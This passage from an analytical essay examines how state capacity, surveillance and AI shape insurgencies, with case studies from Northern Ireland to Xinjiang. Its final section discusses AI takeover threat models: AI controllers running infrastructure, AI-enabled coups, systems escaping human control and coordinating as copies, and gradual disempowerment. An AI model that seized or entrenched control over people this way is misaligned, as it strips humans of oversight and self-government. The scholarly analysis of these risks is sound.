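The strong state prevents more wars of both kinds and ends both kinds sooner. Yet its wars last almost twice as long on average as the weak state's, because most of them are against hardy bands. A researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that state capacity prolongs wars.

For this reason, a weak correlation between capacity and duration doesn't show whether capacity is useful once a war has begun. The size of the bias depends on how many groups failed early, and nobody has a complete list of those. Case histories can help, because they show what a state managed to do against a particular group.

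### Northern Ireland

The Northern Ireland conflict is the longest in a rich country in Fearon's data, and the United Kingdom was the richest country on his list. He dates the conflict from 1969 to 1999, or 31 years. About 3,500 people died, an average of some 113 a year, which is just above his minimum of 100.

The main insurgent group, the Provisional IRA, wanted to end British rule in Northern Ireland and unite it with the Republic of Ireland. The state it fought registered births, paid pensions, ran schools and taxed wages in every street where IRA members lived. Britain's deployment peaked in 1972 at about 28,000 soldiers, or one for every 54 inhabitants. The conflict killed nearly 500 people that year.

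The government had enough administrative capacity to know where people lived and what they earned, but it could not tell from this who belonged to the IRA, and few people in Catholic districts were willing to say. When the authorities began imprisoning suspects without trial in August 1971, soldiers arrested about 340 people in the first raids, using lists so out of date that they soon released around a third of them. Violence rose sharply afterwards.

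Britain's intelligence later improved greatly. The police and army recruited informers throughout the IRA, and an agent known as Stakeknife worked inside the unit that hunted for informers. By the 1980s deaths had fallen to about 100 a year or fewer. The IRA reorganised into smaller cells, which were harder to betray but could not mount a larger war. It never held territory the way the FARC did, and most public services continued to work.

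But Britain did not destroy the IRA. Its members could cross the border into the Republic, and it needed only a few hundred active members. British governments also worked under legal and political limits. They could not deport a Belfast neighbourhood, and trying to would have lost them support at home and in the United States.

The war ended through negotiation. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in 1996 and restored it in 1997. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as most of its people wanted that, and gave Catholic parties a guaranteed share in government. It also provided for the early release of prisoners. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005. A splinter group, the Real IRA, rejected the settlement and killed 29 people in Omagh four months after the agreement.

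State capacity seems to have kept the conflict small, while a change in who shared power helped to end it. This is one case, and we can't know how a poorer state would have fared against the same organisation. But it shows that a rich, well-administered state can fail for three decades to eliminate even an insurgency that has little chance of winning.

### Western Ukraine and the Baltic after 1944

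The Soviet government was poorer and harsher than Britain's, and it did eliminate its insurgents. The Red Army drove the Germans out of western Ukraine and most of the Baltic region in 1944, and nationalist guerrillas there turned to fighting Soviet rule. The largest group, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, had tens of thousands of fighters at its height. In Lithuania, about 30,000 people fought as partisans over the whole period.

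Organised resistance lasted for most of a decade. Soviet forces killed the Ukrainian commander, Roman Shukhevych, in March 1950 and captured the Lithuanian leader, Jonas Žemaitis, in 1953. A few people hid in the forests for years after that. By their own count, the Soviet authorities killed about 153,000 people in western Ukraine between 1944 and 1952, arrested 134,000 and deported 203,000. These figures are uncertain, and the dead included many civilians, but the reported death toll is more than forty times that of Northern Ireland, in less than a third of the time.

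At first the Soviet state lacked local knowledge. It had ruled these regions for less than two years before the German invasion, and many of its officials came from elsewhere. Large troop sweeps killed many guerrillas in 1944 and 1945 but did not end the resistance. The security police then stationed small garrisons in the countryside, armed local militias and recruited many informers, often by threatening people they had arrested. They also sent out captured guerrillas who had changed sides to pose as members of the resistance, so farmers could not be sure that the guerrillas they fed were real.

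Mass deportation worked differently, by removing the people who supplied the guerrillas and frightening the rest into joining collective farms. Soviet forces deported more than 75,000 people from western Ukraine in October 1947 and more than 90,000 from the Baltic republics in March 1949. They chose many of these people because a relative was in the resistance, so someone had to compile lists of families. The collective farms put the harvest under official control, which made it harder for a household to give food away unnoticed.

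Collective punishment often drives people to rebel, but here it eventually helped end the rebellion. The guerrillas could offer almost no protection, because the Soviet army was overwhelming and communist control of the surrounding countries left them no safe border to cross. No foreign sponsor could send substantial help, and RAND's results on sponsorship suggest that this alone would have made the guerrillas' defeat likely.

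These campaigns also show that the way researchers date wars can affect their results. The 13 wars that Fearon groups under Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union have an estimated median length of 2.3 years, the shortest of any region. Nine of them followed the fall of communism, and the other four appear to be the 1946 Soviet outbreaks in Fearon and Laitin's list. A war ends in such data when large-scale killing stops, so years of hiding and small ambushes may not count.

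The Soviet Union could keep a garrison in a district for years, move whole families and control the food supply, but it could not make people accept its rule. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Ukraine left in 1991, and people there remember the guerrillas as national heroes, although some Ukrainian units massacred Polish civilians during the war.

Britain had more money and better records than the Soviet Union, but it faced far tighter limits on what it could do to the population. Ranking the two states by capacity would not show which of them destroyed its insurgents. The outcomes differed partly because of coercion that Britain was unwilling to use, and partly because the IRA, unlike the guerrillas in the forests, had an open border.

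### When rebels turn to terrorism

People who can't form a guerrilla army may still be able to plant a bomb. Terrorism, meaning attacks by small secret groups that aim to frighten a wider public, needs no territory and very few members. A strong state could therefore have fewer insurgencies and more terrorism.

Cullen Hendrix and Joseph Young (2014) tested this idea in *Weapon of the Weak?* by separating military capacity from bureaucratic and administrative capacity. States with large, technologically advanced armed forces had more terrorist attacks, while states with better administration had fewer. Hendrix and Young reason that a powerful army makes open rebellion hopeless, so the state's opponents turn to terrorism to avoid fighting the army. Good administration helps the police find small groups, and it may give people fewer reasons to join them.

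The result for armies has other possible explanations. A government may enlarge its armed forces because it already faces terrorism, and powerful states make enemies abroad who then attack them at home. Lists of terrorist attacks also rely on news reports, which are more complete in countries with a free press. Well-administered countries often have a free press, so this bias would tend to hide the benefits of good administration. The finding that well-administered countries have fewer attacks is therefore more convincing than the result for armies.

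The IRA's later campaign fits the idea that groups change their methods when open fighting becomes too dangerous. In the early 1970s its members fought gun battles with soldiers in Belfast and Derry. By the 1990s some of its most damaging attacks were lorry bombs in London and Manchester. A handful of people could prepare these attacks, and tanks and artillery are of no use against such a small group living among civilians.

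Terrorism seldom defeats a government. RAND found that insurgents who attacked civilians indiscriminately tended to lose, while those who chose their targets and avoided killing bystanders did better. But a small group can keep up a campaign for decades without winning, and it may kill too few people to appear in the data on civil war. The Basque separatist group ETA killed more than 800 people, most of them after 1975, and did not disband until 2018. RAND left it out of its study because it had killed too few.

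## How have digital surveillance and AI changed what existing states can police?

A bombing campaign by a few dozen people is hard to stop because the police don't know which few dozen to arrest. East Germany went further than almost any other state in using people to find out. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff in 1989, about one for every 180 inhabitants, although more than 13,000 of them were soldiers. It also had around 189,000 informers, according to research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs described in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Staff and informers together made up about one person in 60. The true number of informers may have been lower, because some had several cover names and many never reported anything.

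The Stasi opened letters, tapped telephones and wrote down what informers told it about their colleagues, neighbours and relatives. It kept files on about 5.6 million people, some of them West Germans, and its archive holds 111 kilometres of files, according to the reference article *Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records*.

The Stasi's surveillance did not save the East German regime in 1989. That June it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, so it had a good idea of who the regime's organised opponents were. But on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and most of them had never belonged to any such group. Tens of thousands of others had already left through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. The authorities had thousands of armed men ready in Leipzig but did not order them to shoot, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev,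 was unwilling to send troops to rescue the government. Files help a government arrest 2,500 activists, but they make little difference against a crowd of 70,000, which it can stop only with soldiers who are willing to fire.

East Germany never had an insurgency, and the Stasi may be part of the reason. But the country was also fairly rich and hosted many Soviet troops, so we can't tell from this case how much the Stasi's files contributed.

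### What computers change

The Stasi needed more human labour for every extra person it watched. With software, watching one more person takes very little extra work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes an August 2018 contract in which a city police department in north-eastern China ordered a facial-recognition system that could cover at least 30 million people. Watching that many people at the Stasi's ratio would have taken about half a million staff and informers.

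Computers also make it easy to link records. China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the government approved in 2001, connects local population databases across the country. These databases contain each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household, and a separate list names people whom the police consider a threat. Scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations check identity cards against these records. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) reports an official's account that when someone on the list, such as a persistent petitioner, books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. A clerk with paper files could have made the same connection, but probably not in time for the police to act.

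A government with such a system needs fewer human watchers. Xu argues that rulers now seldom copy the Stasi because in-person surveillance damages trust and economic growth, and because a large secret police may threaten the ruler. Fewer layers of officials also mean fewer chances to take a bribe or hide bad news, which should help populous countries most. But officials still decide who goes on the list, so one with a grudge can misuse a database as easily as a paper file.

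Somebody also has to act on the information, and this can take a surprising number of people. Suppose that a country has I insurgents and C other people, and that a system flags a share h of the insurgents and a share f of everyone else. The share of its flags that are correct is

hI/(hI + fC)

In an invented example, a country of 20 million people has 2,000 insurgents, and a surveillance system flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags about 202,000 people, of whom 1,800, or one in 112, are insurgents. If an officer can investigate 50 people a year, checking every flag would take about 4,000 officers a year. If the system flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 3,800 flags, nearly half of them correct, and 76 officers could check them all in a year.

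Existing systems can be that accurate at recognising faces. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. But the software compared passers-by with a list of people the police already wanted. Working out which of 20 million people secretly feed or shelter rebels is much harder, because a person's face doesn't show whether they support the rebels. Facial recognition therefore helps most after an informer, an intercepted call or a captured document has supplied a name.

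### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest by combining 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of about 3 million government contracts. They found 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government between county and province) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with a lot of facial recognition therefore often have a lot of unrest, and a simple comparison might suggest that the technology causes it.

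Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. When unrest occurs somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether people elsewhere turn out too. They tested whether weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect on it where the police had already bought more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a one standard deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

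Surveillance cameras alone did not reduce the effect of the weather, but cameras combined with facial recognition cut it by more than half. This makes sense if the hard part is identifying the people on film. When other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought facial recognition, it made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't just due to well-run cities buying modern software. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked desk jobs.

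Most of these events were far from insurgency. An average prefecture had 2.4 a quarter, of which only 0.6 were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Unlike protesters, who gather in public and often in front of cameras, insurgents choose places where nobody will see them. The study is good evidence that facial recognition discourages people in Chinese cities from protesting, and the technology may also hinder urban bombers. But the study provides very little evidence about its effect on a band in the hills. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

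### More arrests and less welfare

Unlike Beraja and colleagues, who measured what citizens did, Xu measured how officials used better information. His theory divides a dictator's opponents into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who join them. A government that can't tell the two apart has to spend on welfare and public services to keep the moderates at home. A government that can identify the radicals may arrest them instead, which is cheaper. In the invented example above, police who choose flagged people at random have to investigate 112 to find one insurgent with a poor system, but only about two with a good one.

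Xu tested the theory by comparing about 2,860 Chinese counties, some of which the Golden Shield reached earlier than others. About 40 prefectures had completed its first phase by 2005. A difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in spending in those prefectures' counties with the change elsewhere, suggests that the system then raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 percent. A second method, which controls for each county's spending the year before, gives 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

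The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, using lists that human rights groups helped compile. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13, which he describes as almost a doubling. The result held when he excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

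Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with completed surveillance systems. These counties spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security, and about 31 million less on welfare, than would otherwise have been expected. If the weak-state account is right that people cooperate more with officials who protect and serve them, this shift could be dangerous, because a government that spends less on earning goodwill depends more on its surveillance continuing to work.

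Digital surveillance may become less effective over time. By 2017 the pilot counties were no longer arresting more people than other counties. Xu suggests that they had already imprisoned most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which. In a separate study of ordinary citizens, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes people more obedient, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of breaking the rules.

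People may also resent being watched. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 respondents in China, asking about four increasingly intrusive surveillance measures, beginning with cameras in public places. They argue that reactions depend on how intrusive a measure is and on whether people realise that the state intends it as a means of control. Disapproving of a camera in a survey is, however, very different from joining a rebellion.

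### The internet and killing in Syria

The war in Syria is a better test of a theory of insurgency, because the government was fighting armed rebels and did not control large parts of the country. It also had unusual power over the internet. In 2011 access depended mainly on one state-owned provider, and the government spied on users with commercial software and detained people to get their Facebook passwords.

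*Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) argues that a government at war has to choose between monitoring the internet and shutting it down. Leaving it on lets the government read what its opponents write and find particular people. A shutdown makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government can no longer monitor them online. Gohdes therefore expected more targeted violence where the internet worked and more indiscriminate violence where it didn't.

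Records of killings between 2011 and 2015 fit this prediction. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief summarising her book, Gohdes reports that government violence was highly targeted where Syrians had internet access, and more indiscriminate where the government had slowed or cut it. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground who could collect intelligence.

This last finding qualifies Kalyvas's argument that selective killing depends on territorial control. Gohdes's results suggest that a government can now learn the names of some targets without controlling the area where they live, relying on a local informer, or taking years to develop trustworthy local agents.

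It is harder to show that internet access caused the difference. Gohdes found that the government timed large shutdowns to coincide with its offensives, when it would probably have killed people indiscriminately anyway. Shutdowns have also coincided with killings outside civil war. Iran cut off the internet during mass protests in November 2019, and its security forces killed demonstrators under cover of the blackout. A shutdown may therefore signal that a government has decided on mass violence, as well as being a reason its violence is poorly aimed.

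Better targeting did not win the war for the Syrian government. It survived for years with Russian and Iranian help, then collapsed within two weeks in late 2024, when rebels attacked and much of its army stopped fighting. The government still had its surveillance files when it fell, as East Germany's leaders did in 1989.

### Phones in Africa and Iraq

Better communications help armed groups as well as governments. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, compared maps of mobile phone coverage in Africa with the locations of organised violence, using data from 2007 to 2009. Violence was significantly and substantially more likely in places with coverage, even after they controlled for fixed differences between countries and between small areas within them. They argue that phones help armed groups coordinate and keep their members working together.

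Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword*, found the opposite in Iraq. Their data on the growth of the country's phone network between 2004 and 2009, during the American occupation, showed that better coverage reduced insurgent violence. Phones also helped the insurgents, who could use them to set off bombs, and their leaders, who could use them to keep track of their men, as Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* explains. But American forces could listen in, and intercepted calls helped them find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Phones also let civilians report insurgents from home, which is much safer than walking to a police station.

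Insurgents have disagreed about which side benefits from phone networks. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, observe that rebels in Afghanistan and India attacked the networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that did too little to keep theirs running. If the Iraqi insurgents understood their own interests, their threats are some evidence against the finding that coverage reduced their violence. They may have valued coordination more than they feared informers, or they may have misjudged their interests.

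Both studies can be right if the effect of phone coverage depends on how often the state can act on tips. Suppose a new phone tower lets rebels carry out ten more attacks a year but also brings the authorities 50 tips, and acting on a tip prevents half an attack on average. An army that acts on 80 percent of the tips prevents 20 attacks, so violence falls by ten. An army that acts on 10 percent prevents only two or three, so violence rises by seven or eight. The two effects cancel at 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but American forces in Iraq did have interception equipment, helicopters and soldiers nearby, while many African governments had few of these in their remote provinces.

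If this explanation is right, a new network makes strong states safer and weak states more violent, so technology may widen the gap between them. But some of the difference may come from how attacks are reported. Journalists hear about an attack more easily if witnesses can phone them, so better phone coverage could raise the number of reported attacks in Africa even if the actual number stayed the same. The evidence from Iraq also comes from only one war, with a foreign army that very few governments could match.

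### Xinjiang

China has built its densest known surveillance system in Xinjiang, a north-western region of roughly 25 million people, about half of them Uyghurs or members of other mostly Muslim minorities. Riots in the regional capital, Ürümqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur militants killed dozens of civilians in attacks on a railway station and a market in 2014. The government responded with a campaign against terrorism and separatism, which grew much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016.

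A police database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform was at the centre of the campaign. It combined checkpoint records, camera footage and phone data with details officials entered by hand, such as a family's electricity use or whether someone had relatives abroad. The system flagged people for investigation. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to internment camps and formally detained another 706.

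The Chinese government needed many people to run this system. Researchers counted about 100,000 security posts in Xinjiang in official job advertisements in the year to July 2017. If the authorities filled them all, there was about one new recruit for every 240 inhabitants, not counting existing police, which is not far from the Stasi's full-time ratio. Many worked in about 7,500 small police stations, often only a few hundred metres apart in the cities. The party also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families, where they asked about prayer and watched how people behaved at home.

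Machines added to this workforce rather than replacing it. Beraja and colleagues found that police elsewhere in China hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. The difference may lie in what each government wanted. A city government that wants to deter protests can use cameras for much of its surveillance. In Xinjiang the authorities wanted to change how millions of people lived, and they needed guards for the camps and officials who could enter homes. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe surveillance in China more generally as a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations.

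The Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since the end of 2016. If this is true, mass detention could explain it even if the database can't pick out militants. Outside estimates put the number of people in the camps at up to a million or more, and a government that locks up a large share of a region's young men will lock up most of the potential rebels among them even if it chooses badly. Militants in Xinjiang also already had little chance of forming an insurgency, because they had few weapons and no safe base across the border. The region therefore shows how much control a rich state can impose with both machines and people, and at what human cost, but we can't tell from it how much the machines would achieve alone.

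The best statistical studies can't settle this either. Xu's results hold when Xinjiang is excluded, and Beraja and colleagues left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts.

Even this system did not prevent open protest. In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, crowds in the city demonstrated against the government's pandemic rules. Protests spread to Beijing, Shanghai and other cities. Police used phone records and cameras to track down some participants, but within two weeks the government had dropped most of the rules. The Ürümqi protesters were mostly Han Chinese, whom the system watched less closely than it watched Uyghurs.

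### Drones and cameras in countries at war

Poorer governments can now buy much of this technology. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Armed drones are also now cheap enough for governments that could never afford a modern air force. If a lack of equipment were the main problem for weak states, they should be winning more of their wars.

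India is the most encouraging case for governments. Its forces flew surveillance drones over the forests of Bastar during their final campaign against the Maoists, but they also relied on new police camps and on paying fighters to surrender. A drone can show ten people walking through a forest at night, but the government still needs someone who knows the district to tell whether they are guerrillas or villagers gathering leaves, and police to go and check.

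Mali's government has far less reach on the ground. It began to receive armed Turkish drones in late 2022 and used them to attack rebel positions across the country. Yet in the autumn of 2025 JNIM, a jihadist coalition that belongs to al-Qaeda, burned so many fuel tankers on the roads to the capital, Bamako, that the government closed schools and universities for two weeks. The state could destroy convoys and camps from the air, but it could not protect tankers on a few main roads. It is also no longer the only side able to attack from the air, because JNIM has learned to drop explosives from small commercial drones.

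Myanmar's military government has installed facial recognition cameras in major cities, making life there dangerous for its opponents. But the BBC estimated that the military fully controlled only about a fifth of the country's territory in late 2024, more than three years after it seized power. In 2025 the army recovered several towns from rebel groups, partly with the help of drones. By then it had also conscripted tens of thousands of men, and China had pressed some of the rebels to stop fighting. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can say how much the drones contributed.

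## What would the argument imply if AI systems ran the infrastructure?

Few people have written about whether humans could sustain an insurgency against AI systems that ran power, communications, logistics, administration and policing. Writers on AI have asked the related question of what would happen to political power if rulers no longer needed human soldiers and officials. They make little use of research on civil war, and Fearon and Laitin wrote about human governments. Any estimate of how long a human armed group could last under AI control is therefore an untested inference from two literatures that barely refer to each other.

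### Rule without human agents

In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked what would allow a totalitarian government to last. He notes in a summary on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. A dictator's successors may not share his beliefs, especially if they can see how people live in freer countries. A regime can isolate its future leaders from such influences, but it then falls behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are moves towards a world government, which would have no rivals, and technology that solves the problem of succession. As he recalled on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and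 last for at least another thousand, while admitting that this involved guesswork.

Advanced AI might solve the succession problem, according to *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. Software doesn't age and is easy to copy exactly, so an institution run by AGI could store a detailed record of its goals and check each new system against it. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power could destroy it, though it doesn't claim that this is likely.

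Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and could automate their security forces. People could lose their influence this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. For years, this shift might even look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

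In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a similar argument about small groups seizing power. Anyone seizing a country has so far needed many others to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to the plotters could replace those people. A commenter on a forum post about the report replied that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because most humans would oppose the plot and so could not help keep the systems in check. If this is right, people trying to rule through AI could easily end up handing power to it.

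In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe a society gradually becoming powerless with hardly any opposition. He expects serious attempts at revolt, because disruptive technology has provoked them before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Professionals who lose their jobs to AI may also be better at organising than those workers were.

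These precedents are better evidence that people would rebel than that a rebellion would survive. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the British government suppressed the textile workers before England had a professional police force. Whether rebels could survive under AI control depends on what Fearon and Laitin emphasise: whether the controller can find them, whether civilians will inform on them, and whether the controller's agents obey.

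### Finding the rebels

AI would make the biggest difference where people already leave records. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AGI to make monitoring much cheaper. Police now look through camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but software could monitor every camera continuously. Governments could then act on violations they now overlook. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall a driving program that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and traffic officers usually let it pass, but regulators could see every case when software did it.

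AI could also filter out false alarms. In the invented country of 20 million people with 2,000 insurgents, a poor surveillance system flagged 1,800 insurgents and about 200,000 innocent people. Suppose AI then reads everything on file about each of them, clears 99 percent of the innocent people and keeps 90 percent of the insurgents. That leaves 1,620 insurgents and 2,000 innocent people, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are correct. Investigating them all within a year would take about 72 officers instead of 4,000. But this assumes the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same phone records, whatever made an innocent person look guilty the first time will probably do so again.

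People could also use AI to hide. Bullock and colleagues describe a "legibility arms race" in which individuals use AI to disguise their money, messages or identities, while billions of AI agents working for their users generate more activity than anyone can follow. They therefore think AGI could leave governments either far too strong or too weak to govern. But this arms race would help human rebels only if they had AI that the controller did not run. If the same systems ran the infrastructure and answered people's private questions, anyone who asked them for help with hiding would reveal the attempt to the controller.

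In villages with few phones, cameras or electronic payments, an AI controller might begin with little more information than an ordinary government has, and would then need informers. A villager informs if the benefit, B, exceeds the expected punishment, ρL, where ρ is the chance that the rebels identify the informer and L is the harm they would then inflict. AI could reduce ρ because no clerk or interpreter would need to learn the informer's name. But if only a few people knew where the rebels slept, the rebels could still guess who had talked. Informers would also need physical protection at night.

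The effect on B, the benefit of informing, is harder to predict. Many people might refuse to help machines against their neighbours, but Jedlička expects AI to create human supporters, or "AI-loyalists", among people whose jobs depend on it. He also expects some people to become attached to AI systems that care for them or keep them company. He does not discuss informers, but these groups seem the most likely to become them. Foreign occupiers have usually found some people willing to inform, as the Germans did in Greece, so hostility to an alien ruler would probably not stop everyone from informing.

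Informers and bystanders also have to believe that they will be safer staying out of the rebellion. Weak governments often destroy this belief when their soldiers loot villages or punish everyone in them. Machines would have no reason to loot, and they might identify rebels accurately enough to leave other people alone. But a human government also spares most of its people because it needs them to work, pay taxes and fight. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI could remove this need, a controller might lose little by destroying a whole district instead of identifying the rebels in it. Fearon and Laitin's argument concerns governments that want to go on ruling a population, so we can learn little from it about a controller that has no use for one.

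### Would AI agents be more obedient?

Rebels benefit when officials take bribes, pursue private grudges or refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not be corrupt, build up their own followings or defy orders out of conviction, as long as someone controlled them. But if humans have lost control of the AI systems, at least some no longer do what their operators intended. They might still obey one another, for instance because they were copies with the same goals, but that is an assumption, and systems that escaped human control may not obey one another either.

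Even perfectly obedient copies of an AI system would have a weakness that human officials don't, because they would all make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of 1,000 districts has an official with a 5 percent chance of misreading some new kind of evidence. If the officials' mistakes are independent, about 50 of them get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them do. If copies of one AI system with the same error rate run the districts instead, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with the copies, rebels might occasionally go unnoticed across the whole country. This might not last, because a controller that discovered the mistake could correct every copy at once, while retraining 1,000 officials would take much longer.

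AI might also need fewer layers of supervision. A system that read cameras and meters directly would lose less information than a government whose reports pass from one official to the next. Large populations would then be easier to govern, which would weaken one of Fearon and Laitin's explanations for why populous countries have more civil wars.

However, somebody or something still has to act on the information. Bullock and colleagues describe a test in which a government used software to detect fraud. Inspections confirmed that the firms the software identified as fraudulent did not exist. But the tax department had no clear procedure for following up, and its response was slow and inconsistent. A controller with perfect information could have the same trouble as long as it relied on human staff.

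### Running a grid and governing a village

Controlling infrastructure gives a great deal of administrative capacity but only a little coercive capacity. A system that runs a power grid may have data on how much electricity a village uses every hour, but not on who slept in a barn there last night. If armed men are in the village, the system can cut off the power, but this punishes everyone there and may not affect the armed men much.

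Spruk argues that the parts of state capacity complement one another, so improving one has a larger effect when the others are strong. As a simple illustration, suppose effective capacity is administrative capacity multiplied by coercive capacity, each scored from 0 to 1. A controller with 0.9 for administration and 0.1 for coercion has an effective capacity of 0.09. Perfecting its administration would raise this only to 0.10, while doubling its coercive capacity would raise it to 0.18. On this view, better record-keeping would add little to an AI system's power over a village if the system could send little force there.

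Robots could supply that presence, but most existing robots are unsuited to the work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, mostly machines that stay in one place in a factory. Military robots can do more. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, although people operated the machines remotely. Policing a village for years is harder than taking a position, because it requires telling guerrillas from visiting relatives. Bullock and colleagues note that AI models that do well in controlled settings often struggle with the variety of the real world. Jedlička thinks forecasters pay too much attention to technology, but accepts that physical and energy constraints will almost certainly limit future robots.

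Machines also need maintenance. Suppose a controller puts ten robots in each of 100,000 villages, each robot breaks down once a year, and a technician can repair 200 a year. The controller then needs 5,000 technicians, whereas stationing ten police in each village would take a million people. Each technician would have far more bargaining power than an ordinary villager, but 5,000 people are much easier to watch than a million. The 5,000 doesn't include the people who make the spare parts, generate the electricity and mine the metals. The most advanced computer chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, and those factories depend on suppliers in many other countries.

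As long as AI systems needed this human labour, they would share some of the weaknesses of human governments. Workers could bargain, steal or quit, and the controller would have a reason to keep them fed and reasonably safe. People could have some influence without taking up arms. If robots could do the mining, manufacturing and repairs themselves, people would lose that influence. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect protest to become less effective as the state comes to depend less on human cooperation.

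People would also depend on the controller. The Vietcong lived among farmers who grew their own rice, but most people in cities get their food, water and money through systems that AI might run. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy organised around AI could stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, or use so much land and energy that people could no longer afford the necessities of life. A rebellion could then collapse from hunger without the controller identifying any rebels. A human government that starved its entire population would soon run out of soldiers and taxpayers, so research on insurgency offers little guidance about this possibility.

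### Poor people under a strong controller

Income per head works as a proxy for state strength because, in most countries, it rises together with government revenue and the reach of the state's roads and offices. AI could break these links. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that AGI could cause steep falls in wages, followed by unrest. Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy while human productivity collapses. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. In that outcome, most people could be as poor as anyone in Fearon and Laitin's data, while the AI systems running the infrastructure had more resources than any government has ever had.

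Fearon and Laitin's statistical model cannot be used to predict what would happen under AI rule. It gives an otherwise median country an 18 percent chance of civil war over a decade if income per head is $573, and a 1 percent chance if it is $9,505. If people lived on $573 a year while an AI controller had $9,505 to spend for each of them, both estimates would apply, and we could choose between them only by knowing why income predicts war. If poor countries have more wars because low incomes make people easier to recruit, AI rule would produce many recruits. But if the reason is that their governments are weak, few of those recruits would survive for long against a well-funded controller.

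Oil states are the nearest existing parallel. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can ignore its people's wishes when it doesn't need their taxes. Oil states also tend to know little about their citizens, a weakness an AI controller might not share, since it would learn a great deal just by running phones, payments and deliveries. It could be as indifferent to people as an oil state and still know more about them than any tax office does.

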